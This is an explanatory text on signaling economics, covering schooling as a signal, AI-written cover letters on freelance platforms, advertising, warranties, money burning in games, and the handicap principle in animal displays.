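Employers may also know more about the students in the diploma study than about dropouts who take the GED. Someone who narrowly failed the exam at the end of high school still attended for years, and an employer may be able to see that without asking for the diploma. A dropout who left at 16 has a shorter record of attendance. If so, a GED could be worth more than a diploma to people near the passing score, even though high-school graduates earn far more than GED holders overall. The lack of a diploma effect also leaves open whether the years of schooling are themselves a signal.

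### Other people's schooling

If education is a signal, its value depends on who else has it. Suppose three equally large groups of people produce 1, 2 and 3. In a town without a university, the lowest group drops out of high school and earns 1, while the other two finish and earn their average of 2.5. A university then opens and the top group goes there. Employers now know that people who finished high school but didn't go to university produce 2, so the pay of that group falls from 2.5 to 2.

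Someone in the middle group for whom finishing high school costs 1.2 would finish when it raised the wage by 1.5, but drops out now that it adds at most 1. Under human capital theory, this person would have no such reason to drop out, because high school teaches as much as before and finishing it is more attractive to anyone who might continue to university.

Bedard (2001), in *Human Capital versus Signaling Models*, tested for signaling with surveys of young Americans from the late 1960s and early 1970s. High-school dropout rates were higher in labor markets that contained a university, which signaling predicts and which is hard to explain if education only builds skills. But places with universities may differ in other ways, such as offering teenagers more jobs, and the comparison doesn't measure how much of the return to schooling comes from signaling. The finding is compatible with the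 weak diploma results if employers look at how many grades people completed and give little weight to the certificate.

### How quickly employers learn

A misleading credential is worth less if employers soon discover a worker's actual ability. Economists can estimate how fast employers learn this if they have a measure of ability that employers lack, such as a test score from a survey. At first, employers can base pay only on what they see, including schooling. As they watch people work, pay should depend more on the ability that the test measures and less on schooling.

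In *The Speed of Employer Learning*, Lange (2007) made the first estimate of how quickly employers learn workers' productivity, finding that employers' initial errors fall by half within three years. Suppose a credential initially leads an employer to overpay a worker by $1,000 a year, and the error halves every three years. The worker would gain about $4,300 over a 40-year career, compared with $40,000 if the employer never learned.

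The faster employers learn how able a worker is, the less of the return to schooling can be signaling. Lange puts signaling's share below 25% for a wide range of assumptions. The limit also depends on how heavily people discount the future, because the gains from a signal come early in a career while the gains from skills last. In terms of the credibility condition, learning reduces what a dishonest sender gains from being believed. It also reduces the honest sender's gain, since employers would eventually recognize an able worker without the credential.

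The GED results don't fit this pattern. For the first two years, GED holders in the first comparison earned less than people with the same scores and no certificate, and their advantage appeared only later. A signal should matter most at the start, when employers know least. Perhaps the certificate helped people get jobs that offered training, which took time to raise their pay. Tyler and colleagues count the benefits of such training as part of the signal's value, although the training would add to workers' skills.

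Employers may also never finish learning how productive a worker is. In later work with Lisa Kahn, Lange used measures of performance as well as pay and found that workers' productivity keeps changing, so employers are always catching up. Pay differed significantly from productivity at every level of experience. New signals could therefore still be useful later in a career, but employers may learn little from a degree earned at 22 about how someone's productivity has changed since.

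### Private and social returns

Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, argues that data can reject the pure versions of both theories but can do little more to show how much each contributes. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, offer a way to measure each contribution, using laws that made some Norwegians stay in school longer. Such a law changes people's schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability, and its effect on their wages depends on whether employers know about the law.

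Suppose an extra year of school raises output by 5%, and people who choose the extra year would have been 3% more productive anyway. Now suppose a law requires a worker to stay for that year. An employer who doesn't know about the law assumes the worker chose to stay and pays 8% more. This is the private return, which includes the value of the signal. An employer who knows about the law pays only 5% more, because the extra year reveals nothing about the worker's ability. This is the social return, the part that comes from higher output. The first employer's premium should also shrink toward 5% as the employer learns what the worker can do.

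Norwegian municipalities adopted the change at different times. Aryal and colleagues assume that employers knew about it in central municipalities but not in others. They estimate a private return of 7.9% per year of schooling and a social return of 5.5%. The difference, 2.4 percentage points, is about 30% of the private return, slightly more than the 25% limit that Lange found under most of his assumptions.

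The result assumes that employers knew about the laws in central municipalities but not in non-central ones. If some did know about the laws in non-central municipalities, the true private return is above 7.9%, and if some were unaware of the laws in central ones, the true social return is below 5.5%. Either error would make signaling look less important than it is. The estimate could also be biased in either direction if a year of school raised productivity by different amounts in the two kinds of municipality, because the 2.4-point gap would then include a difference in teaching or in local jobs.

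The share could also be quite different for a university degree, since the Norwegian laws affected only compulsory schooling. Universities select their students, which might make a degree a stronger signal, but they also teach specialized skills that some employers need. Autor asks why finance and consulting firms recruit at MIT when they have no direct use for much of the engineering and computer science taught there. The firms may want people who could get into MIT and finish a hard course, or they may value the general problem-solving skills the course taught.

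## What happens when AI makes a costly signal cheap?

A degree takes years to earn, but many other signals are only a page of writing. A cover letter tailored to a job suggests that the applicant read the advertisement and thought the job was worth some effort. Large language models such as ChatGPT can write that letter in seconds, so anyone can now send the same signal with little effort.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) uses a recommendation letter as an example of costly signaling. In a simplified version, a professor knows whether a student is strong or typical, while an employer thinks the two are equally likely. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one. A weak letter takes the professor no effort, and a strong letter takes effort worth 4. The professor gains 10 if a strong student gets the job but only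 3 if a typical one does. The professor therefore writes strong letters only for strong students, and the employer hires those students.

If AI cuts the cost of a strong letter to 1, the professor will write one for typical students too. An employer who hired everyone with a strong letter would now lose 0.5 per student on average, so employers stop hiring based on letters. The professor used to net 6 from each strong student and now gets nothing. The letter worked through differential benefit, and it stops working once its cost drops below 3.

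### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Much of the evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker understood the goal of the task, and these counted double. The other four were relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal got no credit for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The total score could range from 0 to 18. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. This time averaged a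 minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In that period, a score one standard deviation higher (about three points) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was $149. Employers had no use for the proposal itself, so they must have valued what it revealed about the worker. The same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when spending more time on it, and workers who had spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A minute and a half is not long, but the average job attracted 29 applications, so the expected gain from each one was also small.

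| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut with the same effect as one extra point | About $9 | About $3 |
| Did a higher score predict a five-star rating? | Yes | No |

The value of a high score began to fall after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and fell further after April 2023, when Freelancer.com gave many paying members a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower. Time spent on an application still predicted a five-star rating, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text. Scores varied more than before, but employers now learned little from the differences between proposals.

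Hiring records don't show how able each applicant was, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate it. In the model, as in Spence's, effort is easier for able workers. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's ability and minimum acceptable pay from their price and effort. Then they simulated the same market without written signals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability got jobs 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth got them 14% more often.

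This is partly because able workers tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers choose mainly on price. Among the fifth of workers who needed the most pay, the ablest got jobs 24% less often and the least able 39% more often. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because the lower pay made up for hiring less able workers.

These figures come from a simulation in which written signals disappear completely. The real market had not gone that far by 2024, when a better proposal still had some value. The model also assumes that able workers find it easier to put in effort, so "ability" here partly means whatever made workers willing to spend time on a proposal.

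### How a few users affect everyone

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used 5.5 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs in 2023 to study the launch of Freelancer.com's writing tool. They measured tailoring by how many keywords an application shared with the job description. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants) weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers by 79%.

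Workers used the tool for only 17% of applications, but employers had to discount every well-tailored letter because they couldn't tell which ones AI had written. Suppose half of 100 applicants are strong, and that 30 strong and 5 weak applicants send tailored letters. A tailored letter then comes from a strong applicant 86% of the time, and a generic one 31% of the time. If 17 of the applicants who would have sent generic letters use AI to tailor them, 5 of them strong and 12 weak, the share from strong applicants falls to 67% for tailored letters and stays at 31% for generic ones. The gap between the two shrinks by a third, and employers give less credit to strong applicants who wrote their own tailored letters.

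The tool initially raised its users' chance of a callback by about 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%, though the estimate is imprecise and the benefit faded after two months. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rates of hiring or job completion.

Most users sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of an offer rose by 0.31 percentage points, about half the average offer rate for AI-written applications. Employers may notice improvements that a keyword count misses. Workers may also edit more carefully when a job suits them, in which case the editing itself would explain less of the increase.

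### Whom the tool helps more

AI doesn't always make a signal less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which 343 people wrote cover letters or business pitches. Each wrote for a field they had worked in and for one they had not, first alone and then with access to ChatGPT. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. They knew which writers had access to ChatGPT.

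Access to ChatGPT made these judgments 4% to 9% less accurate. The lower figure is the increase in the evaluators' uncertainty, and the higher one is the increase in their errors in percentage terms. The loss was modest, since the difference in plain squared errors was too small to detect. The evaluators found it harder to tell which writers were experts, but their average estimate of how likely a writer was to be an expert was 45% with or without ChatGPT.

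For writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT improved accuracy, although the result was statistically clear on only one of the two measures. The explanation in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* is that the effect depends on whom the tool helps more. Suppose experts' pitches score 6 on average and novices' pitches score 4, and scores vary considerably within each group.

| What the tool adds | Experts' average | Novices' average | Gap |
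|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 for experts, 2.5 for novices | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 for everyone | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2.5 for experts, 1 for novices | 8.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

If the tool adds exactly 2 to every pitch, evaluators can subtract it and lose nothing. But if some people get more out of the tool than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, the extra variation acts as noise. A small advantage for experts is therefore not enough to improve accuracy. (In theory, a tool that lifted novices far above experts would improve it too, because a poor pitch would then be the mark of an expert.)

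In the experiments, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts when the writers came from English-speaking countries, and experts more than novices when they came from other countries. The covariance between expertise and the boost from ChatGPT was −0.034 for the first group, +0.056 for the second, and −0.012 for all writers together. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that a fluent novice can keep questioning ChatGPT until the pitch sounds expert, while a less fluent writer needs to know the field's vocabulary to guide it. Later models may need less guidance, so the pattern could have changed since 2023.

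In the other studies, weaker writers gained more. On Freelancer.com, the best writers' applications improved 27% less than the worst writers'. *Labor market signals* (2026), a Tilburg University study based on two field experiments with cover letters, also found that weaker applicants improved most. Their better letters didn't bring more interviews, because language models mainly improved standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

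### A dearer signal

Employers can respond to easy imitation by expecting more, and *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models the consequences. In the model, applicants are either strong or weak, and the employer sees the quality of an application but not how the applicant produced it. A company sells AI assistance for a subscription fee plus a usage charge.

Suppose an applicant gains $100 from being taken for strong instead of weak. Each unit of quality costs a weak applicant $10 to produce by hand and a strong one $6. With AI, each unit costs the weak applicant $4 and the strong one $3, which covers editing time and a $1 usage charge, but each must first pay $12 for a subscription.

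Without AI, strong applicants can prove themselves with 10 units, because copying them would cost a weak applicant the full $100. This is the Riley outcome from Spence's model, and it costs each strong applicant $60.

Weak applicants adopt AI at fewer units than strong applicants do. It saves them $6 per unit, so the subscription pays for itself at 2 units, while strong applicants save only $3 per unit and need 4. Between 2 and 4 units, each additional unit costs a weak applicant $4 with AI and a strong applicant $6 without it, so the strong applicant's total cost advantage shrinks.

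| Units of quality | Weak applicant's cost | Strong applicant's cost | Strong applicant's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 | $12 | $8 |
| 3 | $24 | $18 | $6 |
| 4 | $28 | $24 | $4 |
| 8 | $44 | $36 | $8 |
| 22 | $100 | $78 | $22 |

If most applicants are strong, the result can be pooling. Suppose 80% are strong and everyone sends 2 units. The employer can't tell them apart, so it treats each as average, which is worth $80 to an applicant. A strong applicant would gain another $20 by standing out. Under the D1 test, a slightly better application wouldn't achieve this, because a weak applicant could make the same improvement for less. The strong applicant's cost advantage doesn't get back to $8 until 8 units, which would cost an extra $24, so nobody tries. Both kinds of applicant are better off than without AI, but the employer learns nothing from the applications. With other numbers,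 some weak applicants join the pool while the rest give up, which reveals that they are weak.

If only half of the applicants are strong, standing out is worth $50, and strong applicants separate themselves from the rest. They now need 22 units to deter imitators. They pay $78 instead of $60, and the employer learns the same thing it would have learned without AI.

Cheap imitation can therefore raise total spending. Copying has to cost a weak applicant $100 whatever the technology, so when each unit gets cheaper, strong applicants need more units. Their total spending depends on the ratio of their unit cost to a weak applicant's, which is 60% by hand and 75% with AI, excluding the subscription. If AI had cut their cost to $2 per unit, or 50% of a weak applicant's, they could have spent less than before.

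If the charge for use just covers the cost of computing, the $12 subscription is a transfer to the AI company, and the other $66 is effort and computing used up in signaling. If competition then eliminated the subscription fee, strong applicants would need 25 units and use up $75 instead of $66. Vaccari shows that competition between identical tools can reveal who is strong, but that it then uses more resources than a monopoly that also reveals who is strong.

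AI companies may also profit from making imitation easier. In Vaccari's model, making an AI tool easier for weak applicants to use raises the standard that strong applicants must meet. Strong applicants then buy more AI, even if no weak applicant buys any.

### When more verification brings less information

An employer could ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Strong applicants have a larger advantage in a trial than in writing, so in the model they rely on the trial first and use writing only to make up any shortfall. A trial demanding enough to put off every weak applicant makes the writing unnecessary. With a shorter trial, the outcome depends on how the AI company responds.

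In one of Vaccari's examples, 95% of applicants are strong. When there is no trial, the AI company earns most by selling to strong applicants, who use its tool to prove their ability. If an outside rule makes employers offer a trial that provides 90% of the deterrent they need, strong applicants have little left to prove in writing, so they buy less AI. The company then earns more by redesigning its tool and prices for weak applicants, who can now match the strong ones in both the trial and the writing. As a result, the employer can no longer tell strong applicants from weak ones, as it could before the rule.

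The example proves that this reversal is possible, but not that it is common. It relies on one AI company that can adjust its product and prices to the employer's policy. A milder form of this response occurs when some weak applicants already pool with strong ones. As the trial gets longer, the company aims for a lower standard of writing, which keeps more weak applicants in the pool, so the employer learns less from the longer trial than it otherwise would. An employer who foresees this may decide that a longer trial isn't worth paying for.

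### What receivers can use instead

Work histories are one alternative to cover letters, since an applicant can't build up years of reviews quickly. After Freelancer.com launched its AI cover letter tool, the link between a worker's review ranking and callbacks grew by about 5%, though the link with job offers didn't change. Relying on reviews favors established workers over newcomers, who have no other way to show what they can do if letters no longer distinguish applicants.

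Evidence from Upwork, a similar website, suggests the opposite. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers from 2021 to March 2026 and measured how well different kinds of information predicted who got work. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the combined importance of workers' profiles, credentials and reputations fell by about 7.8% compared with unexposed categories, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. If AI makes workers' output more alike, clients have less reason to care who does the job. Both findings may be right, because reviews can become more important relative to cover letters even if information about the worker matters less overall.

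Receivers can also pay for better evidence. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators offered about $2 (6% to 9%) more per applicant for a background check or market research when the writer had access to ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, recruiters' most popular alternative was an interview. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let employers learn about ability on the job. All of these shift some of the cost from the sender to the receiver, who can't interview everyone.

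A fee for each application would put the cost back on the sender. It works if a hopeless application is worth less than the fee and a promising one is worth more, but it also excludes good applicants who can't afford it. A quota avoids this by making applicants give up one chance to take another. Freelancer.com combined the two in 2023, when workers could make 6 bids a month for free, 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. Someone with 6 bids has much more reason to save them for suitable jobs than someone with 100 at about 9 cents each. Only the plans with 100 or more bids included the AI writing tool. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterward.

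A strict quota also has limits. Suppose AI makes thin scientific papers easy to write, and a website where scientists post their work responds by limiting each person to two papers a month. A scientist with five papers ready has a reason to hold back the weakest three. But the quota also delays someone with five good papers, and it doesn't discourage someone whose only paper that month is thin. If most of the growth in submissions comes from people who submit no more than two papers a month, the total will keep rising.

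## When do advertising, warranties and burned money reveal quality?

Sellers can persuade buyers that a product is good by paying for television advertising or by promising to replace the product, such as a washing machine, if it breaks. Advertising persuades if the seller of a good product gains more from being believed than the seller of a bad one does, and a warranty persuades if the promise costs the seller of the good product less.

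### Advertising and repeat customers

The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that an advertisement can inform buyers even if its content is useless to them. His argument concerns experience goods, such as restaurant meals, whose quality people learn only by trying them. More people come back for a good product than for a bad one, so the seller of a good product can afford to spend more on attracting first-time buyers.

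Suppose two companies each launch a soft drink. Nobody tries an unadvertised drink, and both companies break even on first purchases. Repeat purchases bring in a profit of $10 million if the drink is good and $4 million if it is bad.

| Advertising budget | Maker of the good drink ends up with | Maker of the bad drink ends up with | Who would advertise, if buyers took the budget as proof of quality |
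|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $7 million | $1 million | Both |
| $6 million | $4 million | −$2 million | Only the maker of the good drink |
| $11 million | −$1 million | −$7 million | Neither |

Any budget between $4 million and $10 million separates the two companies. The campaign costs both the same, so it works through differential benefit, like Sally's fee. Buyers need to know roughly how much the company spent, but nothing else from the advertisement.

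The result changes if the bad drink is much cheaper to make, because its maker then earns more from each person it fools. Suppose first purchases bring in $1 million for the good drink and $9 million for the bad one. Including repeat purchases, the good drink earns $11 million and the bad one $13 million, so its maker can match any budget its rival can afford.

Kihlstrom and Riordan analyzed in 1984 how production costs affect the signal. In one of their models, good companies eventually become known for quality whether or not they advertise. Repeat customers will come anyway, so advertising only adds early sales, which are worth more to a company with lower unit costs. Advertising therefore signals quality only if quality requires specialized assets that raise a company's fixed costs but not its unit costs. In their other model, companies that don't advertise never become known, as in the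 soft-drink example. Advertising might then signal quality even if a bad product costs somewhat less per unit.

### Why a high price can help

A company can also signal quality through its introductory price. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modeled a company that chooses both a price and an advertising budget, and Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal*, explain why the company might need both. When a good product costs more to make than a bad one, its seller loses less profit on each first purchase that a high price prevents. But the seller also loses more repeat purchases, because more of those buyers would have come back.

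Suppose a good product costs $14 to make and a bad one costs $8. At a price of $20, the buyers include bargain hunters, who will never return, and potential regulars. Out of 10 potential regulars, 8 would return to the good product but only 2 to the bad one, and each returning buyer would buy three more times at $25.

| Introductory price rises | Buyers who leave | Profit lost on the good product | Profit lost on the bad product |
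|---|---|---|---|
| From $20 to $25 | 10 bargain hunters | $60 | $120 |
| From $25 to $30 | 10 potential regulars | $374 | $272 |

Both sellers gain the same extra revenue from the buyers who stay. The first increase therefore hurts the bad seller more, which makes it a signal with differential cost, but the second would hurt the good seller more. If a price of $25 isn't enough to deter imitation, the good seller does better to keep that price and advertise, because each remaining customer is worth more to it than to the bad seller.

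If the good product cost less to make than the bad one, the good seller would lose more profit than the bad seller from each lost buyer, on the first purchase as well as on later ones. A low introductory price would then signal quality without any advertising.

### An experiment with restaurant ads

Researchers can look for signaling by checking whether better brands charge more and advertise more. Caves and Greene (1996), in *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays*, did this for nearly 200 products rated by the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Price tracked quality more closely in markets where products had more room to differ in quality, and less closely for innovative products and convenience goods. But such correlations are weak evidence for or against signaling, because buyers can read the magazine too, and a signal matters only for what they don't already know.

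Advertisements also remind people that a product exists, which can raise sales without changing anyone's opinion of its quality. Sahni and Nair separated these effects in an experiment on Zomato, an app for finding restaurants. In August and September 2014, the app randomly assigned 265,975 users in 13 Asian cities to one of three groups. One group saw no ads, another saw ads that looked like ordinary search results, and the third saw the same ads in the same positions, but labeled as ads. Any difference between the last two groups must come from knowing that the listing was an ad.

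| Users saw | Visited the restaurant's page | Called the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| No ads | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Ads without a label | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| Ads with a label | 1.18% | 0.055% |

The label raised calls by 77%. An unlabeled ad brought more visits to a restaurant's page but no detectable increase in calls. Calls are a reasonable stand-in for sales, because 81% of callers in an older sample of calls to restaurants that advertised on Zomato wanted to buy something.

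A signal should matter most to people who know least. When users searched in a city other than their usual one, the label raised page visits from 0.71% to 1.73%. For other users, visits rose only from 1.11% to 1.17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Users searching in unfamiliar cities made too few calls for the same comparison.

The 77% figure is imprecise, because the group without labels made only about 23 calls. The experiment also tested how buyers respond to the signal, not whether advertising would be unprofitable for a bad restaurant. The restaurants didn't pay for these ads, since Zomato gave free space on its app to restaurants that were already buying ads on its website.

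Later ratings suggest that users were right to respond. Sahni and Nair looked up 283 restaurants two years later. Among restaurants with the same rating in 2014, those that had advertised that year scored 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than those that hadn't. This is consistent with better restaurants advertising more, though advertisers may have differed from other restaurants in ways unrelated to signaling.

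### Warranties

Warranties reveal quality because they cost sellers of bad products more than sellers of good ones, as in the used-car example. Michael Spence analyzed them as signals in 1977, and Sanford Grossman did so in 1981. Suppose a good washing machine has a 10% chance of failing and a bad one has a 40% chance. A replacement costs the seller $100, and buyers will pay $25 more for a machine with a warranty. The warranty costs the good machine's seller $10 on average and the bad machine's seller $40, so the first gains $15 by offering it and the second loses $15.

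Any premium between $10 and $40 separates the two sellers, as long as buyers don't change their behavior and sellers keep their word. The table shows what happens to the $25 premium when either assumption fails.

| Situation | Expected cost to the good seller | Expected cost to the bad seller | Who gains by offering a warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers honor every claim | $10 | $40 | The good seller |
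| Careless use raises both failure rates by 20 percentage points | $30 | $60 | Neither |
| Sellers honor only half of claims | $5 | $20 | Both |

Buyers may take less care of a machine they can replace for free. In the second row, a warranty still separates the sellers if the premium rises above $30, but careful buyers then pay for damage that careless buyers cause. Sellers can exclude damage caused by misuse, but then they and their customers have to agree on what caused the damage.

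Sellers may also go out of business before the machine fails, or dispute valid claims until the customer gives up. The warranty in this example deters the bad seller only if that seller expects to honor at least 62.5% of claims. A warranty from a new company that could easily disappear is therefore weaker evidence than the same warranty from an established one. Advertising doesn't have this weakness, because the company can't recover the money by closing down. A seller could get the same effect by depositing money with a third party to cover future claims.

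A warranty wastes less than advertising that serves only as a signal, because the good seller's $10 goes toward replacing buyers' broken machines. But signaling is harder to detect when buyers also value the warranty as insurance. Someone who thinks a machine is equally likely to be good or bad expects a 25% chance of failure, and might pay $25 for the warranty purely as insurance. Sales at that price would not show that buyers had learned anything about quality from the warranty.

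### Getting your way without burning anything

In economics, burning money means visibly destroying some of one's own payoff. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, found that merely having the option to do this can secure a player's preferred outcome. Here the player is trying to show what she will do next rather than reveal a fixed type.

Their example is a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Suppose Maria and Tom want to spend the evening together, but Maria prefers a concert and Tom prefers a football match. They choose separately. The first number in each cell is Maria's payoff and the second is Tom's.

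| | Tom goes to the concert | Tom goes to the match |
|---|---|---|
| Maria goes to the concert | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Maria goes to the match | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, so the game alone doesn't tell them where to go. Now suppose Maria can burn 1 unit of her payoff in front of Tom before they choose. The argument has three steps:

1. If Maria burned 1 and then went to the match, she would get at most 0. She could do at least as well without burning anything, so Tom should infer from a burn that she is going to the concert.
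2. Tom would then go to the concert too, because he prefers 1 to 0. Maria can therefore count on getting 2 by burning 1.
3. If Maria burns nothing and goes to the match, she gets at most 1. Since she could have had 2, Tom should conclude that she is going to the concert even if she doesn't burn anything.

Maria gets 3, and no one destroys anything. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that this works in any two-player game with a finite number of choices if one player can burn money in small enough steps and has a single favorite outcome, and the other player's best response is to go along with it. They repeatedly eliminate any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. This relies on forward induction, which means inferring what people will do from the options they have already given up.

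Being able to burn one fixed amount isn't always enough to secure the better outcome. In another of their games, both players get 90 if they meet at one place, 72 if they meet at another, and 0 if they miss each other. The first player can guarantee an average of 40 without burning anything by choosing between the places at random with the right odds. Burning therefore rules out the worse meeting place only if she burns at least 32, which reduces her payoff there to 40 or less. But then she can get at most 58, so she might still choose not to burn in the hope of getting 72.

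Letting her burn either 33 or 16 solves the problem. If she burned 33 and went to the worse place, she would get at most 39, less than the 40 she can guarantee herself. Burning 33 therefore indicates that she will go to the better place, which secures her 57. If she burned 16 and went to the worse place, she would get at most 56, less than that 57, so burning 16 also indicates the better place and secures her 74. If she burned nothing and went to the worse place, she would get at most 72, less than that 74, so the other player should expect her at the better place even without a burn.

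### Why the argument may fail

The argument depends on how Tom would interpret a burn, but it also implies that Maria has no reason to burn money. If she can get 3 without burning anything, a burn suggests that she hasn't followed the argument, and Tom may no longer be sure where she will go. If his response to a burn isn't reliable, the third step fails. Stiglitz raised a similar objection to the intuitive criterion when he questioned whether a comparison still holds after behavior changes as the argument predicts. Ben-Porath and Dekel also cite the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who observed that people don't see some costly signals, such as burning money, as relevant to the game.

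Ben-Porath and Dekel themselves object that Tom can usually burn money too. If Maria and Tom take turns, the last one able to burn gets their preferred outcome. Whatever Maria does first, Tom can use the same three steps to steer them toward the match. If they burn at the same time, both may do badly even when they want the same thing. In one such game, both players may burn money and then fail to cooperate, because each expected cooperation only if the other didn't burn.

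This problem doesn't arise when the sender is revealing a type. Tom can try to change Maria's plans by burning money in response, but an employer can't change a worker's ability that way.

Education can signal both a worker's ability and their intention to hold out for a high wage. Ben-Porath and Dekel modified Spence's model so that workers and employers bargain over pay, with wages in steps of 0.1. In the only outcome that passes their test, low-ability workers get no education and earn 0.9, while high-ability workers get one unit and earn 1.9. These are the same education levels as in the Riley outcome. Workers also get almost all of what they produce, because the option of getting more education lets them signal that they will hold out.

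### Adding burned money to talk

Burning money can also make a claim about one's type more precise. In the earlier example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally's ability is between 0 and 100 and she wants Rayco to think it is 5 points higher than it is, so only vague claims are believable. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) let the sender burn money as well as talk, and she can then reveal her type exactly.

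Suppose Sally's loss is the square of the distance between Rayco's estimate of her ability and the estimate she wants. If Rayco knows her exact ability, she falls 5 points short and loses 25. Now suppose Rayco expects her to burn 10 for each point of ability. By burning enough to seem d points better than she is, she would reduce her loss from 25 to (d − 5)², a saving of

25 − (d − 5)² = 10d − d².

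The lie would cost an extra 10d, leaving her worse off by d², so her best choice is to burn the honest amount.

Burning money works as a signal here because the benefit of raising Rayco's estimate by a point depends on Sally's ability, while the cost does not. Raising the estimate from 50 to 51 helps her if her ability is 60, but hurts her if her ability is 40, because the estimate is already higher than she wants.

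But revealing the exact ability is expensive for Sally. If every ability is equally likely, she burns 500 on average, for a total loss of 525, compared with about 258 if she only says "below 40" or "40 or above". Rayco would prefer the exact information, which would reduce its average squared error from about 233 to zero, but Sally would bear the cost.

Karamychev and Visser (2016), in *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning*, prove under general assumptions that full revelation is never the sender's best equilibrium. In many standard cases, the sender does best by reporting only broad categories and burning money, if at all, only to shift the boundaries between them or add another. But they also found that full revelation becomes best for the sender if the receiver suffers an extra loss from being caught unprepared.

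A sender can also combine vague talk with exact signals, for example by talking when her ability is low and burning money only when it is high. Austen-Smith and Banks claimed that burning money at high ability could always be added without reducing the number of vague statements in use. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in their proof and showed that the sender may have to give up one of the statements. He also proved that, except in borderline cases, the option to burn money can't make talk informative if talk would be useless without that option.

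People burn much less money than full revelation requires, at least in the laboratory. In *Money talks* (2011), de Haan, Offerman and Sloof had participants play a version of this game with types from 0 to 10. Senders mostly relied on words, which were more informative than even the most optimistic prediction of the standard theory. When the conflict of interest was larger, senders with high types began to burn money to support their exaggerated claims, and receivers found those claims more credible.

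The model that best fit the results left out burned money and assumed that senders dislike lying, but it couldn't explain why some senders burned money anyway. If lying is unpleasant, and bigger lies are more unpleasant, dishonest senders already face a penalty for their words that honest senders don't.

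## Does the handicap principle explain honest animal signals?

Animals also seem to waste resources in front of others. A peacock's train makes him easier for predators to spot and probably makes it harder for him to escape them, yet peahens seem to prefer males with long trains. Charles Darwin explained this by sexual selection, in which a trait that shortens a male's life can still spread if it brings him enough mates. But Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, objected that Darwin had assumed that females prefer such males without explaining what the females gain.

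In 1930, the biologist Ronald Fisher had proposed that showy males were healthier at first, so females that preferred them did well. The preference then reinforced itself, because showy males had showy sons, which attracted females with the same preference. Eventually, an ornament might reveal nothing about health. Zahavi doubted that this could last, because females also judge males by voice, movement and other traits, and those that kept relying on an uninformative ornament would end up with worse mates.

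### Zahavi's two hypotheses

In 1975 Zahavi proposed that the peacock's train is a test of strength. A male that survives despite his train has shown that he is strong, which a male without one has not. Many biologists already accepted that ornaments have costs. Zahavi argued that the cost gives the ornament its value, and that mate choice works only if the preferred trait makes a male less likely to survive. He suggested that the same reasoning might explain why warblers sing in the open, and why kittiwakes fight over nest sites in the middle of a colony while safe sites elsewhere stay empty.

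Two years later, in *The Cost of Honesty*, Zahavi (1977) replied to critics with a different mechanism, in which males adjust their ornaments to their condition. Young or weak deer, for example, grow small antlers or none. He thought it reasonable to assume that an ornament of a given size costs a strong male less than a weak one, so a male that grew one too large for his condition would be worse off. He argued that the cost of honest display could be very small as long as males grew only what their condition could support.

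Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that biologists have confused the 1975 and 1977 hypotheses ever since. An ornament is informative under the 1975 hypothesis because weak males that have it tend to die, and under the 1977 hypothesis because weak males don't grow a large one.

### Why a fixed handicap fails

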